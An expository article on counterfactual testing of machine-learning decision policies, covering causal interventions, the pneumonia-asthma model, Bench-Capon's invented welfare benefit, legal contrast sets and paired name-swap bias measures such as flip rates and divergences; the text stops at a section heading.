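# Counterfactual testing of machine-learning decision policies

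## What a counterfactual test asks about a decision

Counterfactual testing is a way to find out what a machine-learning system's decisions depend on. The tester changes something specific in a case, runs the system on both versions, and compares the decisions. For example, a bank might resubmit a loan application with only the postcode changed, or a hospital might remove one diagnosis from a patient's file to see whether the predicted risk changes. Researchers have also applied the method to language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots), game-playing programs and robots.

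A counterfactual test examines a decision policy, a rule that maps what a system observes to a decision. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, write a policy as $\pi(d \mid \mathbf{pa}_D)$, the probability of taking decision $d$ given the values of the variables that the decision-maker can see. Often a plain function $d = f(x)$ is enough, where $x$ is the application file and $d$ is "approve" or "reject". When a person has written the function, anyone can read it to see what it depends on. A learned policy comes from a training process that adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples, and reading those numbers rarely reveals the rule.

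Developers usually check a learned policy by measuring its accuracy on held-out cases, which are examples kept back from training. High accuracy shows that the policy gets the right answer on cases like the ones it trained on, but not how it does so. Suppose that in every record a bank holds, the applicants with a savings account are exactly the applicants with a steady job. A policy that looks only at the savings entry and a policy that looks only at the job entry will then make the same decision on every held-out record, so their accuracy will be identical however many such records the bank collects. The policies differ only on applicants who have one but not the other, and the records contain no such applicants.

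Real benchmarks have milder versions of this problem. The toolkit in *BenchMarker* (2026) finds multiple-choice items in existing test sets that strong language models can answer without seeing the question. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared the diagnoses that language models made for the same 1,053 patients from different texts. The models picked the right diagnosis group about 13 percentage points more often with a benchmark-style case summary than with a narrative of what the record held when the patient arrived, and about 19 points more often with the discharge history. Deleting every diagnosis term lowered all the scores by 3 to 5 points, but the gap remained, so some other feature of the wording was helping. The study calls this feature a lexical shortcut. A shortcut, here and in the wider literature, is a feature that tracks the right answer in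 the available data but should not be the basis for the decision.

### Observing a value and setting it

Saying what a decision "depends on" requires some causal vocabulary. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for how its direct causes produce it. *Causal Models* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stresses that such a model predicts what would happen if someone intervened in the system, as well as what someone would observe without intervening.

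This example uses three facts about loan applicants, with invented numbers. $J$ is 1 if the applicant has a steady job, $S$ is 1 if she has a savings account, and $R$ is 1 if she repays. Half of all applicants have a steady job, and 80% of them have savings, compared with 20% of the rest. Applicants with a steady job repay 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time, whether or not they have savings. So a steady job is a cause of both savings and repayment, but savings don't affect either of the other two variables.

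An analyst who picks the savers out of the bank's records will find that four in five have a steady job. Their repayment rate is therefore

$$P(R=1 \mid S=1) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82,$$

while the same sum for non-savers gives 0.58. Savings look like a good reason to lend. Now suppose the bank opens a savings account for every applicant. This is an intervention: it sets a variable to a chosen value from outside. The notation is $do(S=1)$, and in the causal model it means striking out the rule for $S$, writing $S=1$ in its place and leaving every other rule alone. Half the applicants still have a steady job, so

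$$P(R=1 \mid do(S=1)) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70,$$

and $do(S=0)$ gives 0.70 as well. Observing the account shifts the expected repayment rate by 24 points. Setting it shifts nothing.

A counterfactual concerns a particular case whose outcome has already happened. Suppose an applicant without a steady job defaulted, and we ask whether she would have repaid with one. For applicants in general, the repayment rate under $do(J=1)$ is 90%. But her default is evidence about the rest of her circumstances, which the model so far has no variable for. We can add a variable $U$, a degree of misfortune between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely, and assume that applicants repay if $U$ is below 0.9 with a steady job or below 0.5 without one. Since she defaulted without a steady job, her $U$ is between 0.5 and 1. If we keep $U$ in that range and set $J=1$, she repays if $U$ is below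 0.9, which has a probability of 80%. Another model might treat misfortune with a job as unrelated to misfortune without one. It fits the same records and predicts the same result for every intervention on the applicants as a group, but it puts her probability of repaying at 90%. The repayment rates alone only narrow the answer to between 80% and 100%. This is why *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, places association, intervention and counterfactual on a ladder where each rung needs stronger assumptions than the one below.

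A learned policy is much easier to experiment on than a borrower. Nobody can rerun her life with a different job, but a tester can rerun the policy on her file with one entry changed and the policy's parameters left the same. The output is the counterfactual decision. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the tester has to run each version several times and compare how often each decision occurs. Comparing past approval rates for savers and non-savers cannot replace editing the file, because those rates are observational and the job entry could account for the whole difference. The tester must also choose whether to hold all other entries fixed, which measures the changed entry's direct effect, or let its consequences change too, which measures its total effect.

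### The model, the world and the intended rule

Suppose the bank's policy approves everybody with a savings account, but repayment depends on having a steady job. The bank's managers had a rule in mind, roughly "lend to people who will repay", that is in neither the software nor the records. Editing the savings entry and rerunning the policy gives information only about the model, not about what affects repayment or what the managers intended.

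*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a large project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict whether a pneumonia patient would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.) A less accurate system on the same project produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

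Asthma patients in the data died of pneumonia less often than average because they usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was effective. Test-set accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the held-out patients had received the same care. The team reasoned that if the rule-based system had learned the pattern, the neural network had too. It chose logistic regression for use on patients, mainly because nobody could tell what else the network might have learned. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 patients from one of the project's datasets, it again predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain.

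A counterfactual test could have checked the team's guess about the network directly. The team would change the asthma entry from "yes" to "no" in each file, leave the rest alone, and see whether the predicted risk goes up. A rise would show that the network's output depends on that entry. It would not show what asthma does to patients, because the new prediction is not an estimate of how the patient would have fared with healthy lungs. An unchanged prediction would not rule out the guess, since the files also listed wheezing and chronic lung disease, which could partly stand in for the asthma entry. Finding information about asthma inside the network would not confirm the guess either, because a model may encode a fact without using it.

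Later writers disagree about what the model should have done with asthma. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, object to the usual account, in which the model learned something false. The model estimated well how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know the patient's chance of surviving at home. The original researchers had stated their assumption that the two would be close for low-risk patients, and it failed for asthma patients. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) gives a slightly different target, the risk of death if every patient received care of the same quality. Caruana (2022), in slides for a talk, called the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who pay for care as hospitals actually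 deliver it, but said it needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment.

The insurer and the hospital could run the same test on the same model, get the same result, and rightly reach opposite verdicts. Lasko and his co-authors seem right that the main problem was a mismatch of questions, but if anything this makes testing more useful, because the accuracy figures didn't reveal the mismatch. It was discovered only because someone could see how the prediction varied with one entry.

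### Two ways to fail

Once the intended rule is stated, a policy can fail by changing its decision when it should not, or by keeping the same decision when it should change. Testing for only one of these failures is nearly useless, because a policy that rejects every applicant passes any test of indifference to postcode, while one that reacts to every detail of the file passes any test of responsiveness to income.

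Repairing the pneumonia model can fix one failure and leave the other. Caruana and colleagues suggest either removing the asthma term or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raises the risk score. With the term removed, flipping the asthma entry no longer changes the prediction. But if the intended rule concerns survival at home, a patient with asthma should receive a higher risk score than an otherwise identical patient without it, so a model that scores them the same is still wrong.

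Irrelevant changes to an input can easily alter the decisions of current systems. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a model built specifically for making decisions, on 30 scenarios that require applying the rule that two things together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. The order of the answer options was irrelevant, but Jev's accuracy averaged 39.8% when the combined option came first and 52.3% when it came second. In two scenarios, accuracy swung between 0% and 100% depending on the order.

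Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested for the opposite failure in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. They took sound papers on artificial intelligence and broke their logic with small edits. For example, they edited a paper that had measured a 5% gain in accuracy so that it also mentioned an "even greater improvement of 7%" that no experiment supported. They then had automatic systems review the original and damaged versions, and compared the reviews' scores, share of positive statements and number of comments on soundness. A second batch of edits changed only spelling, grammar or layout, to show how much the reviews changed when the logic stayed the same. The broken logic had no significant effect on the reviews. The comparison is fair because a reviewer only has to become somewhat more critical on average, without naming the planted flaw.

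Trying to fix one failure can cause the other. In *ClinDet-Bench* (2026), language models applied clinical scoring systems almost perfectly when the case was complete, but they often gave a verdict even when missing facts left the result open. Pushing the models towards abstaining helped with those cases, but it also made them abstain on incomplete cases where the known facts settled the result.

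Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, found signs of both failures in the same models. Four language models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to choose whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, cancelling earned nothing, and inspection deducted 0, 10, 30 or 60 points. If every undetected problem became a failure, finding one in time would save 150 points. The evidence would therefore be worth 15 points at a stated 10% chance of a problem, enough to justify only the two smallest deductions, and 105 points at a 70% chance, enough to justify any of them. Yet raising the chance from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by only 13 percentage points for o3, 14 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always inspected. Some of the problems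 were trivial documentation errors, so the ideal increase is smaller than this arithmetic implies, but probably larger than the increases observed. The models did respond strongly to how severe the problem might be.

Replacing a mention of scattered background records with a mention of a named report that might exist flipped between 48% and 80% of the decisions Tafveez selected for the purpose. These flips are weaker evidence of a reaction to presentation alone than they appear, because the selected decisions were already close to flipping and the rewording also changed the sentences about probability and severity, so it was not a minimal edit.

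In any counterfactual test, someone has to decide what counts as irrelevant. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) holds that a model analyzing data should change its estimate when the data or the question changes, but not when the instruction changes from "determine the effect" to "show that prices increased". For multiple-choice problems, *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) treats shuffling the candidates as preserving the problem, whereas adding a candidate may change it. Testers can misjudge which changes are irrelevant. *FormInv* (2026), which rewords mathematical statements to see whether a model's true-or-false answers stay the same, recorded a 22% failure rate on one set of rewordings. Seven of the rewordings turned out to have changed the meaning, and without those seven the rate was about 11%.

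### Tests and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is different from a counterfactual test. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that people subject to automated decisions be told, for example, that the bank refused their loan because their income was £30,000 and would have agreed at £45,000. The ideal explanation describes the smallest change that produces the other decision, or in the paper's phrase the "closest possible world" in which it occurs.

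A test fixes the change in advance and finds out what happens to the decision. An explanation fixes the decision and searches for a change. Given a file $x$ and a wanted decision $y'$, the search is for

$$x' \text{ that minimises } \text{distance}(x, x') \text{ subject to } f(x') = y'.$$

The result depends on how one measures distance, since £15,000 of income and five years of age have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several explanations when several nearby changes would alter the decision. Their method requires no knowledge of real-world causes. The applicant learns what would change the model's output, but not whether a higher income would make her more likely to repay.

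Counterfactual explanations can expose a dependence that should not be there, such as when the smallest change that flips the decision involves the applicant's race. They are poor at exposing a missing dependence, because changing a fact that the policy ignores adds distance without bringing the other decision any closer, so the search never selects it. To find out whether its policy wrongly ignores a recent bankruptcy, a bank has to add one to the file and check whether the decision changes.

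In a related exercise in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six language models each received 150 clinical questions and had to make a small, medically plausible change to each case so that a specified different answer became correct. Only 228 of the 900 attempts, about a quarter, were valid. In 57% of the invalid attempts, the change was plausible but did not change the correct answer. In another 26%, the model changed more of the case than necessary.

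## Testing a learned rule one condition at a time

A counterfactual test is easiest to judge when the tester knows the whole rule and can work out what outcome each edited case should have. Real case files seldom come with such a rule, so Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented one to test whether a neural network trained only on decided cases would learn the grounds for the decisions. He argued that there is no way to check this in a field that nobody fully understands.

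### An invented welfare benefit

The benefit covers pensioners' costs when they visit a husband or wife in hospital. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment and spelled out the rule. An applicant qualifies only if she or he meets all six conditions:

1. is at least 60 (for a woman) or 65 (for a man);
2. has paid at least four of the last five contributions;
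3. is married to the patient;
4. is not absent from the UK;
5. has no more than £3,000 in capital;
6. lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Twelve entries in the file determine eligibility: age, sex, the five contributions, marriage, absence, capital, type of patient and distance. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant "noise" entries, for a total of 64. He generated 2,400 training cases, half of them eligible. Among the 1,200 ineligible cases, he made 200 fail each condition on purpose and filled in the other entries at random, so most failed several conditions. Cases generated this way are called ordinary cases below.

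He trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (layers of computing units between the input and the output). On 2,000 new ordinary cases, they were right 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the time.

Bench-Capon then built files that met every condition except possibly the first, and varied the age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, for men and for women. The output should have jumped from 0 to 1 at pension age. The networks with one and two hidden layers instead gave outputs close to 1 at every age, so they would have granted a pensioner's benefit to an otherwise qualified five-year-old. The third network's output changed with age, but its threshold was far too low and differed by 15 years between the sexes instead of five. This network was also the least accurate of the three on ordinary cases. When he varied the distance for both types of patient, the output of all three networks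 stayed near 1.

Steging and colleagues used modern software, repeated each experiment 50 times, and turned these sweeps into scored test sets of 40,000 files each. Their networks with one hidden layer averaged 99% on ordinary cases, 52% on the age-and-gender test and 50% on the distance test. Approving everybody would have scored 42.5% on the age-and-gender test and 50% on the distance test. Rejecting everybody would have scored 57.5% on the age-and-gender test, higher than the networks' average.

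In the general method that Steging and colleagues describe, the tester first confirms that the system is accurate, then uses expert knowledge to build a test set for each condition of interest, and finally compares the outputs with what the rule requires. The comparison is easier to interpret than usual for the invented benefit because no fact about an applicant influences any other. Changing an applicant's age does not change her contributions or her capital, so the direct effect of age is the same as its total effect.

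### How four conditions can score 99%

The networks could miss two conditions with little loss of accuracy because an applicant who fails one condition usually fails others too. Ineligible applicants in the ordinary cases failed 4.1 conditions on average, so a network that does not use age still rejects most applicants who are too young.

Bench-Capon worked out how far this goes. Suppose a network applies $k$ of the six conditions perfectly and assumes that the rest are met. It can only go wrong on the $200(6-k)$ cases that he designed to fail one of the unchecked conditions, and only when such a case happens to meet all $k$ of the checked ones. If a case has an even chance of meeting each checked condition, the expected number of errors is

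$$200\,(6-k)\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k}.$$

The network makes 500 errors among the 1,200 ineligible cases with one condition and 25 with four. It also approves every eligible case, so with four conditions it makes 25 errors in 2,400 cases, which Bench-Capon calculates as an accuracy of 98.95%.

The even chance is a simplification, and the shortcut makes fewer errors under the true odds. Only 6 of the 32 possible contribution records contain four or more payments, and about 30% of the capital values in the replication fall under the limit. A file with random entries therefore meets conditions 2 to 5 together only about 1.4% of the time, and the shortcut makes five or six errors instead of 25. Its accuracy is about 99.8%, so an ordinary test set can hardly distinguish it from the full rule.

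To expose the problem, Bench-Capon tested the networks on data in which every ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. The scores fell to between 72% and 77%. A network that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored two would have scored 83%, since it would wrongly approve a third of the ineligible half. So the networks must also have applied the other four conditions imperfectly, another fault the ordinary test had not revealed.

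### Training on near misses

Training on the same kind of data can improve the networks. Bench-Capon retrained them on 1,200 eligible cases and 1,200 near misses, which fail exactly one condition. The network with three hidden layers never learned this set properly, but the other two scored about 98% on new near misses and still 99% on ordinary cases. Their learned pension ages were about 45 for women and 50 for men, both 15 years too low but with the right gap between them. Their distance cut-off was about 40 miles instead of 50.

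Steging and colleagues tried both kinds of training data at two sizes. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of their networks with one hidden layer.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Near-miss test | Age and gender | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 2,400 with near misses | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
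| 50,000 with near misses | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

Changing 2,400 cases to near misses helped more than using twenty times as much ordinary data. It also lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by almost three points, so that test alone would have made the change look like a mistake.

The two missed conditions are more complicated than the others, but the networks were able to learn them. Steging and colleagues tested this with a simplified benefit that had only those two conditions and no noise entries. Networks with two or three hidden layers scored at least 98% on both conditions, even after training on ordinary cases. In the full version, the networks could score well on ordinary cases without learning these conditions.

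Bench-Capon himself pointed out that this repair is awkward because only someone who already knows the conditions can produce near misses for each of them. He considered whether real claims might be mostly near misses anyway, since people with no hope of qualifying rarely apply. That is plausible, but it assumes that claimants understand the rules.

### A condition that hardly ever decides the case

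Rules for invented benefits might be unusually easy to get wrong, so Steging and colleagues used a real law. Two articles of the Dutch civil code set out when a person must repair damage they have caused. The researchers reduced these articles to five conditions on ten yes-or-no facts. The facts can combine into 1,024 possible cases, and a duty to repair exists in 112 of them.

Networks trained on 5,000 cases, enough to cover the possibilities, were perfect or nearly perfect. Networks trained on 500 cases, which covered about 35% of the possibilities, still scored 98% to 99% on a test set in which half the cases involved a duty. They were weakest on imputability, the requirement that the act can be attributed to the person. Any one of three grounds establishes imputability, so seven of the eight combinations of grounds satisfy the condition.

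The imputability test keeps the other conditions satisfied and varies these grounds. In 112 of its 128 cases (87.5%), the act is imputable and the duty exists, so a network that ignored imputability would score 87.5%. The networks scored between 91% and 94%, but in the other 16 cases, where the output should have been 0, those with three hidden layers gave an average output of 0.875. Steging and colleagues interpret this as wrong decisions in 87.5% of the non-imputable cases, a figure that matches the share of imputable cases only by coincidence.

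That reading is probably somewhat too harsh. The networks made no mistakes on imputable cases, so an accuracy of 91% to 94% means they got about half to three-quarters of the non-imputable cases wrong. This is still a serious failure, and ordinary accuracy could not have revealed it. Of the 912 cases without a duty, only 16 lack imputability and nothing else. Ignoring the condition lowers accuracy on the balanced test by less than one percentage point, and a training set of 500 would contain only four or five cases from which a network could learn it.

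### Unit tests, checklists and contrast sets

Steging and colleagues compare their test sets to unit tests, which programmers write to check one component of a program at a time against known correct outputs. Researchers in language processing had already borrowed the idea. In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList, a framework for listing the abilities a language model needs and writing tests for each. Some of the tests check simple cases, and others edit an input in a way that should either leave the output unchanged or push it in a known direction. The same year, Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which experts make small changes to existing test items, usually so that the correct answer changes.

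Researchers have also tested language models on invented problems similar to the invented benefit. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) describes puzzles in which one witness makes a claim, a second says the first is lying, a third says the second is lying, and so on. The stated rule is to believe a witness unless someone testifies that they are lying, so the original claim stands whenever the number of witnesses is odd. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, answered 72% of these puzzles correctly. It did well with odd numbers of witnesses but badly with even numbers from four upwards, because it tended to accept the first claim. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, solved all 75 puzzles it was given.

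In a harder version, several chains of witnesses attacked the same claim, and the right answer was "no" 91% of the time. The best of the six models that took the full test scored 87%, so always answering "no" would have scored higher than all of them.

Contrast sets for criminal law have shown that training on near misses may not generalize. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases that differ in one legally decisive condition, so the facts establish the charge in only one of them. After further training on such pairs, Qwen3-8B, a small language model, correctly judged about 99% of new cases of this kind. The team then took cases from another collection and removed either the decisive evidence or everything except the accusation. The retrained model found the charge established in 96.5% of these cases, compared with 63% before the training.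 It had apparently learned to recognize how the team wrote its altered cases.

*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) reports a similar result. A model trained with artificial innocent cases predicted a conviction in 83% of 3,412 real South Korean cases that had ended in acquittal. Its training cases were Chinese, so the change of country may explain part of the error. Bench-Capon's repair avoided the problem because the same program generated his training and test cases.

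### Crossing precedent with sympathy

A tester can also vary several factors in one experiment. A factorial design runs every combination of them, which shows the effect of each factor across all settings of the others. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used such a design to test what influenced GPT-4o's decisions when it acted as an appeal judge. They reused the materials from an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges and later on law students.

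The case concerns a military chief whom a war-crimes tribunal convicted of aiding an army that attacked civilians. He appeals on the ground that he never specifically directed his aid at the crimes. Depending on the version, an earlier decision holds either that the law requires such direction, which favors reversal, or that it does not, which favors upholding the conviction. The defendant is either remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, or unrepentant and ridiculed the tribunal. Posner and Saran ran each of the four combinations 25 times.

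Under a strict reading of the law, the precedent should affect the decision and sympathy should not, so the design tests both for ignoring the precedent and for being swayed by sympathy. The table shows Posner and Saran's regression estimates of how much each change altered the share of decisions upholding the conviction, in percentage points.

| Decision-maker | Precedent favors reversal instead of conviction | Defendant is unsympathetic instead of sympathetic |
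|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | +15 | +35 |
| Law students | −32 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | −22 | −6 |

The judges leaned slightly against precedent, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance in a group of 31. Their response to sympathy was statistically significant, although none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent favored conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges upheld it about 40% of the time.

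Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o follows precedent much as the students do. But when the precedent favored reversal, GPT-4o still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o tends to affirm in general, because appeal courts affirm most decisions. The precedent was also persuasive, not binding, so upholding the conviction was not necessarily an error.

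The finding about sympathy is less secure. Posner and Saran also tested newer models that could read the complete file, whereas GPT-4o had needed summaries of the longest documents. Sympathy had an effect in four of the eight runs with these models, though in one of those four it worked against the sympathetic defendant. A difference between the models seems a more likely explanation than the one Posner and Saran suggest, which is that the summaries had removed the subtle cues. By their own description, the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

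GPT-4o's response to sympathy also depended on its instructions. When asked to assess the ruling as a legal scholar instead of deciding as a judge, it did respond to sympathy, endorsing the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often. The result of such a test therefore applies to a model only under the instructions used.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), a follow-up, used three factors and a more ordinary dispute. Two people who live in the same state have a car accident in another, and the court must decide which state's law governs the damages. Kansas caps damages and Nebraska does not. A court in Wyoming applies a fixed rule that selects the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota applies a looser standard that selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Posner and Saran take to be the state where both people live. The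 third factor is which party deserves more sympathy.

A policy is right in exactly half of the eight combinations if it always picks the place of the accident, always picks the shared home state, always avoids the cap, or always sides with the sympathetic party. The design removes the advantage that shortcuts had in Bench-Capon's ordinary cases, where ignoring two conditions lowered accuracy by about 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally expected state in every run. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment chose it 52% of the time.

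GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, scored 100% in South Dakota courts and 0% in Wyoming courts, so it was applying the law of the shared home state regardless of the court's own rule. Its overall score of 50% would look like guessing without the breakdown by court.

### When people disagree about the rule

All these scores depend on a set of correct answers, and for many real decisions people do not agree on what those are. Legal scholars call a concept open-textured when its wording does not settle every case in advance. Bench-Capon and Visser describe open texture as pervasive in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*. The welfare benefit only imitated open texture, as Bench-Capon acknowledged, because its conditions were precise and only hidden from the network.

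Posner and Saran question whether their own answer for South Dakota is right. One judge there chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all happened in Kansas. They scored this as an error but think the standard may allow it. They also suggest that judges who avoided the cap may have been trying to do justice to a badly injured plaintiff, which some theories of law regard as part of a judge's job.

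The choice of key changes the results. If all eight versions count equally, the judges followed the law 61% of the time and GPT-4.1 followed it 50% of the time. If only the Wyoming versions count, where the rule is clear, the figures are 77% for the judges and zero for GPT-4.1.

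## Measuring the effect of changing one fact

Testers can measure how much a decision changes when one fact changes, even without agreement on the correct decision. The standard method is a paired test, which repeats a counterfactual test over many cases. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used a paired test in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* to find out whether a job applicant's name affects a language model's decision to offer a phone interview.

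### A paired test, step by step

First, the tester chooses a fact to change. Gao and colleagues chose race and signaled it only through names that are distinctively Black or White in the United States.

The tester then writes the two versions. Gao and colleagues invented four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, so the test measured the direct effect of the name.

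If a language model writes the edits, someone has to check them. In *UNMASK* (2026), a human reviewer examined 100 model-written edits that had already passed an automatic check. Of these, 98 had removed the intended feature, but only 94 had kept the same correct answer. A 6% error rate matters when the effects under study are often two or three percentage points.

The tester then runs the model on both versions. Gao and colleagues told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no". They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero and ran each version once. At higher temperatures the tester needs several runs, because with only one run of each version, random variation could easily be mistaken for an effect of the edit. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues scored 572 unchanged CVs seven times and compared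 each run's five-person shortlists with shortlists based on average scores. In a typical run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna left out 30% of the candidates on the average-score shortlists, GPT-6.1 Sol left out 18%, and the decision model Jev left out 3%.

The last step is to compare the two sets of decisions, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion.

### Counting flips

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the two decisions differ:

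$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{pairs with different decisions}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 pairs, the model approves the applicant under the first name but rejects her under the second in 70 pairs, and does the reverse in 40. The flip rate is 110 in 1,000, or 11%, but the approval rates under the two names differ by only 3 percentage points because most of the flips cancel out. With 55 flips each way, the flip rate would still be 11%, but the approval rates would be equal.

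McNemar's test checks whether the imbalance is larger than chance would produce. It ignores the pairs with matching decisions. If the name has no systematic effect, each remaining pair is like a coin toss, equally likely to favor either name. With $b$ flips one way and $c$ the other, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|70-40|-1)^2}{110} \approx 7.6.$$

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty and above 7.6 about six times in a thousand, so the 3-point difference is probably real.

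For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, Gao and colleagues counted 953 pairs in which only the candidate with the White-sounding name got an interview and 443 in which only the candidate with the Black-sounding name did. The flip rate was 5.8%, the gap was 2.1 percentage points in favor of White-sounding names, and the formula gives a statistic of about 186. None of the 13 newer models significantly favored White-sounding names, and nine significantly favored Black-sounding ones, by up to 3 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, although they tested only one model from the older generation.

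Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest gap in favor of Black-sounding names. It made different decisions in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but roughly four-fifths of these differences cancelled out because they went in opposite directions.

### Shifts too small to flip a decision

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit that lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. The more likely answer is still "yes", so the flip rate doesn't count the change.

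The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities themselves. If $P$ holds the original probabilities and $Q$ the new ones, then

$$\text{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)} = 0.95\log_2\frac{0.95}{0.85} + 0.05\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.15} \approx 0.073.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. It also depends on the order of comparison, since starting from 0.85 and moving to 0.95 gives 0.101. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) removes this asymmetry by comparing both sets of probabilities with their midpoint $M$, here 0.90 for "yes" and 0.10 for "no":

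$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \| M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \| M) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(0.024 + 0.018) = 0.021.$$

It always lies between 0 and 1.

Neither divergence shows whether "yes" became more or less likely. A signed regression coefficient does. It usually works with log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which in this example fall from 2.94 to 1.73. For each case $i$, the tester records the change in log-odds $\Delta_i$ and the direction of the edit $d_i$, which is $+1$ for a swap to female and $-1$ for a swap to male, and then fits

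$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the direction of the edit does not explain. In this simple form, $\beta$ is the average of $d_i\Delta_i$. Suppose a model has to guess whether four biographies describe professors. Swapping two of them to female lowers the log-odds of "professor" by 0.9 and 0.3, and swapping the other two to male raises it by 0.6 and 0.2. Then

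$$\beta = \frac{-0.9-0.3-0.6-0.2}{4} = -0.5.$$

The plain average of the four changes is only $-0.1$, because the two kinds of swap push in opposite directions.

These measures are more sensitive than the flip rate, but they require access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial systems do not provide.

### When a paraphrase does as much as a gender swap

Yang and colleagues argue that none of these numbers can be interpreted alone. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, after excluding those where the patient's gender is clinically relevant. When they swapped the gender, a small model derived from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question, the model changed 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions, which could be due to chance.

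A larger model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. The difference was statistically significant, so gender did seem to matter, but 1.4 percentage points is only about a fifth of the 7.4%.

Changing a fact in a text also changes the words. Replacing "he" with "she" alters the patient's gender, but it also gives the model a different string of words, which may be more or less common in its training data. Yang and colleagues call every such edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference. Since there are many ways to write the same change, "the effect of gender" is not a single well-defined quantity.

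Two other studies show how much the wording can matter. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that influence models' decisions but don't appear in their written reasoning. They signaled gender in several ways, such as by changing pronouns or first names, or by adding phrases like "male Director". Claude Sonnet 4's measured preference for women in hiring ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points across these versions, though some of the spread may be due to chance.

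In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) found that models misread positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentences called someone White than when they named most other groups. They suspect the models were reacting to unusual wording, because American writers tend to mention race only when a person is not White. If so, changing "Black president" to "White president" changes the person's race and also makes the wording more unusual.

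### Matching the length of the edit

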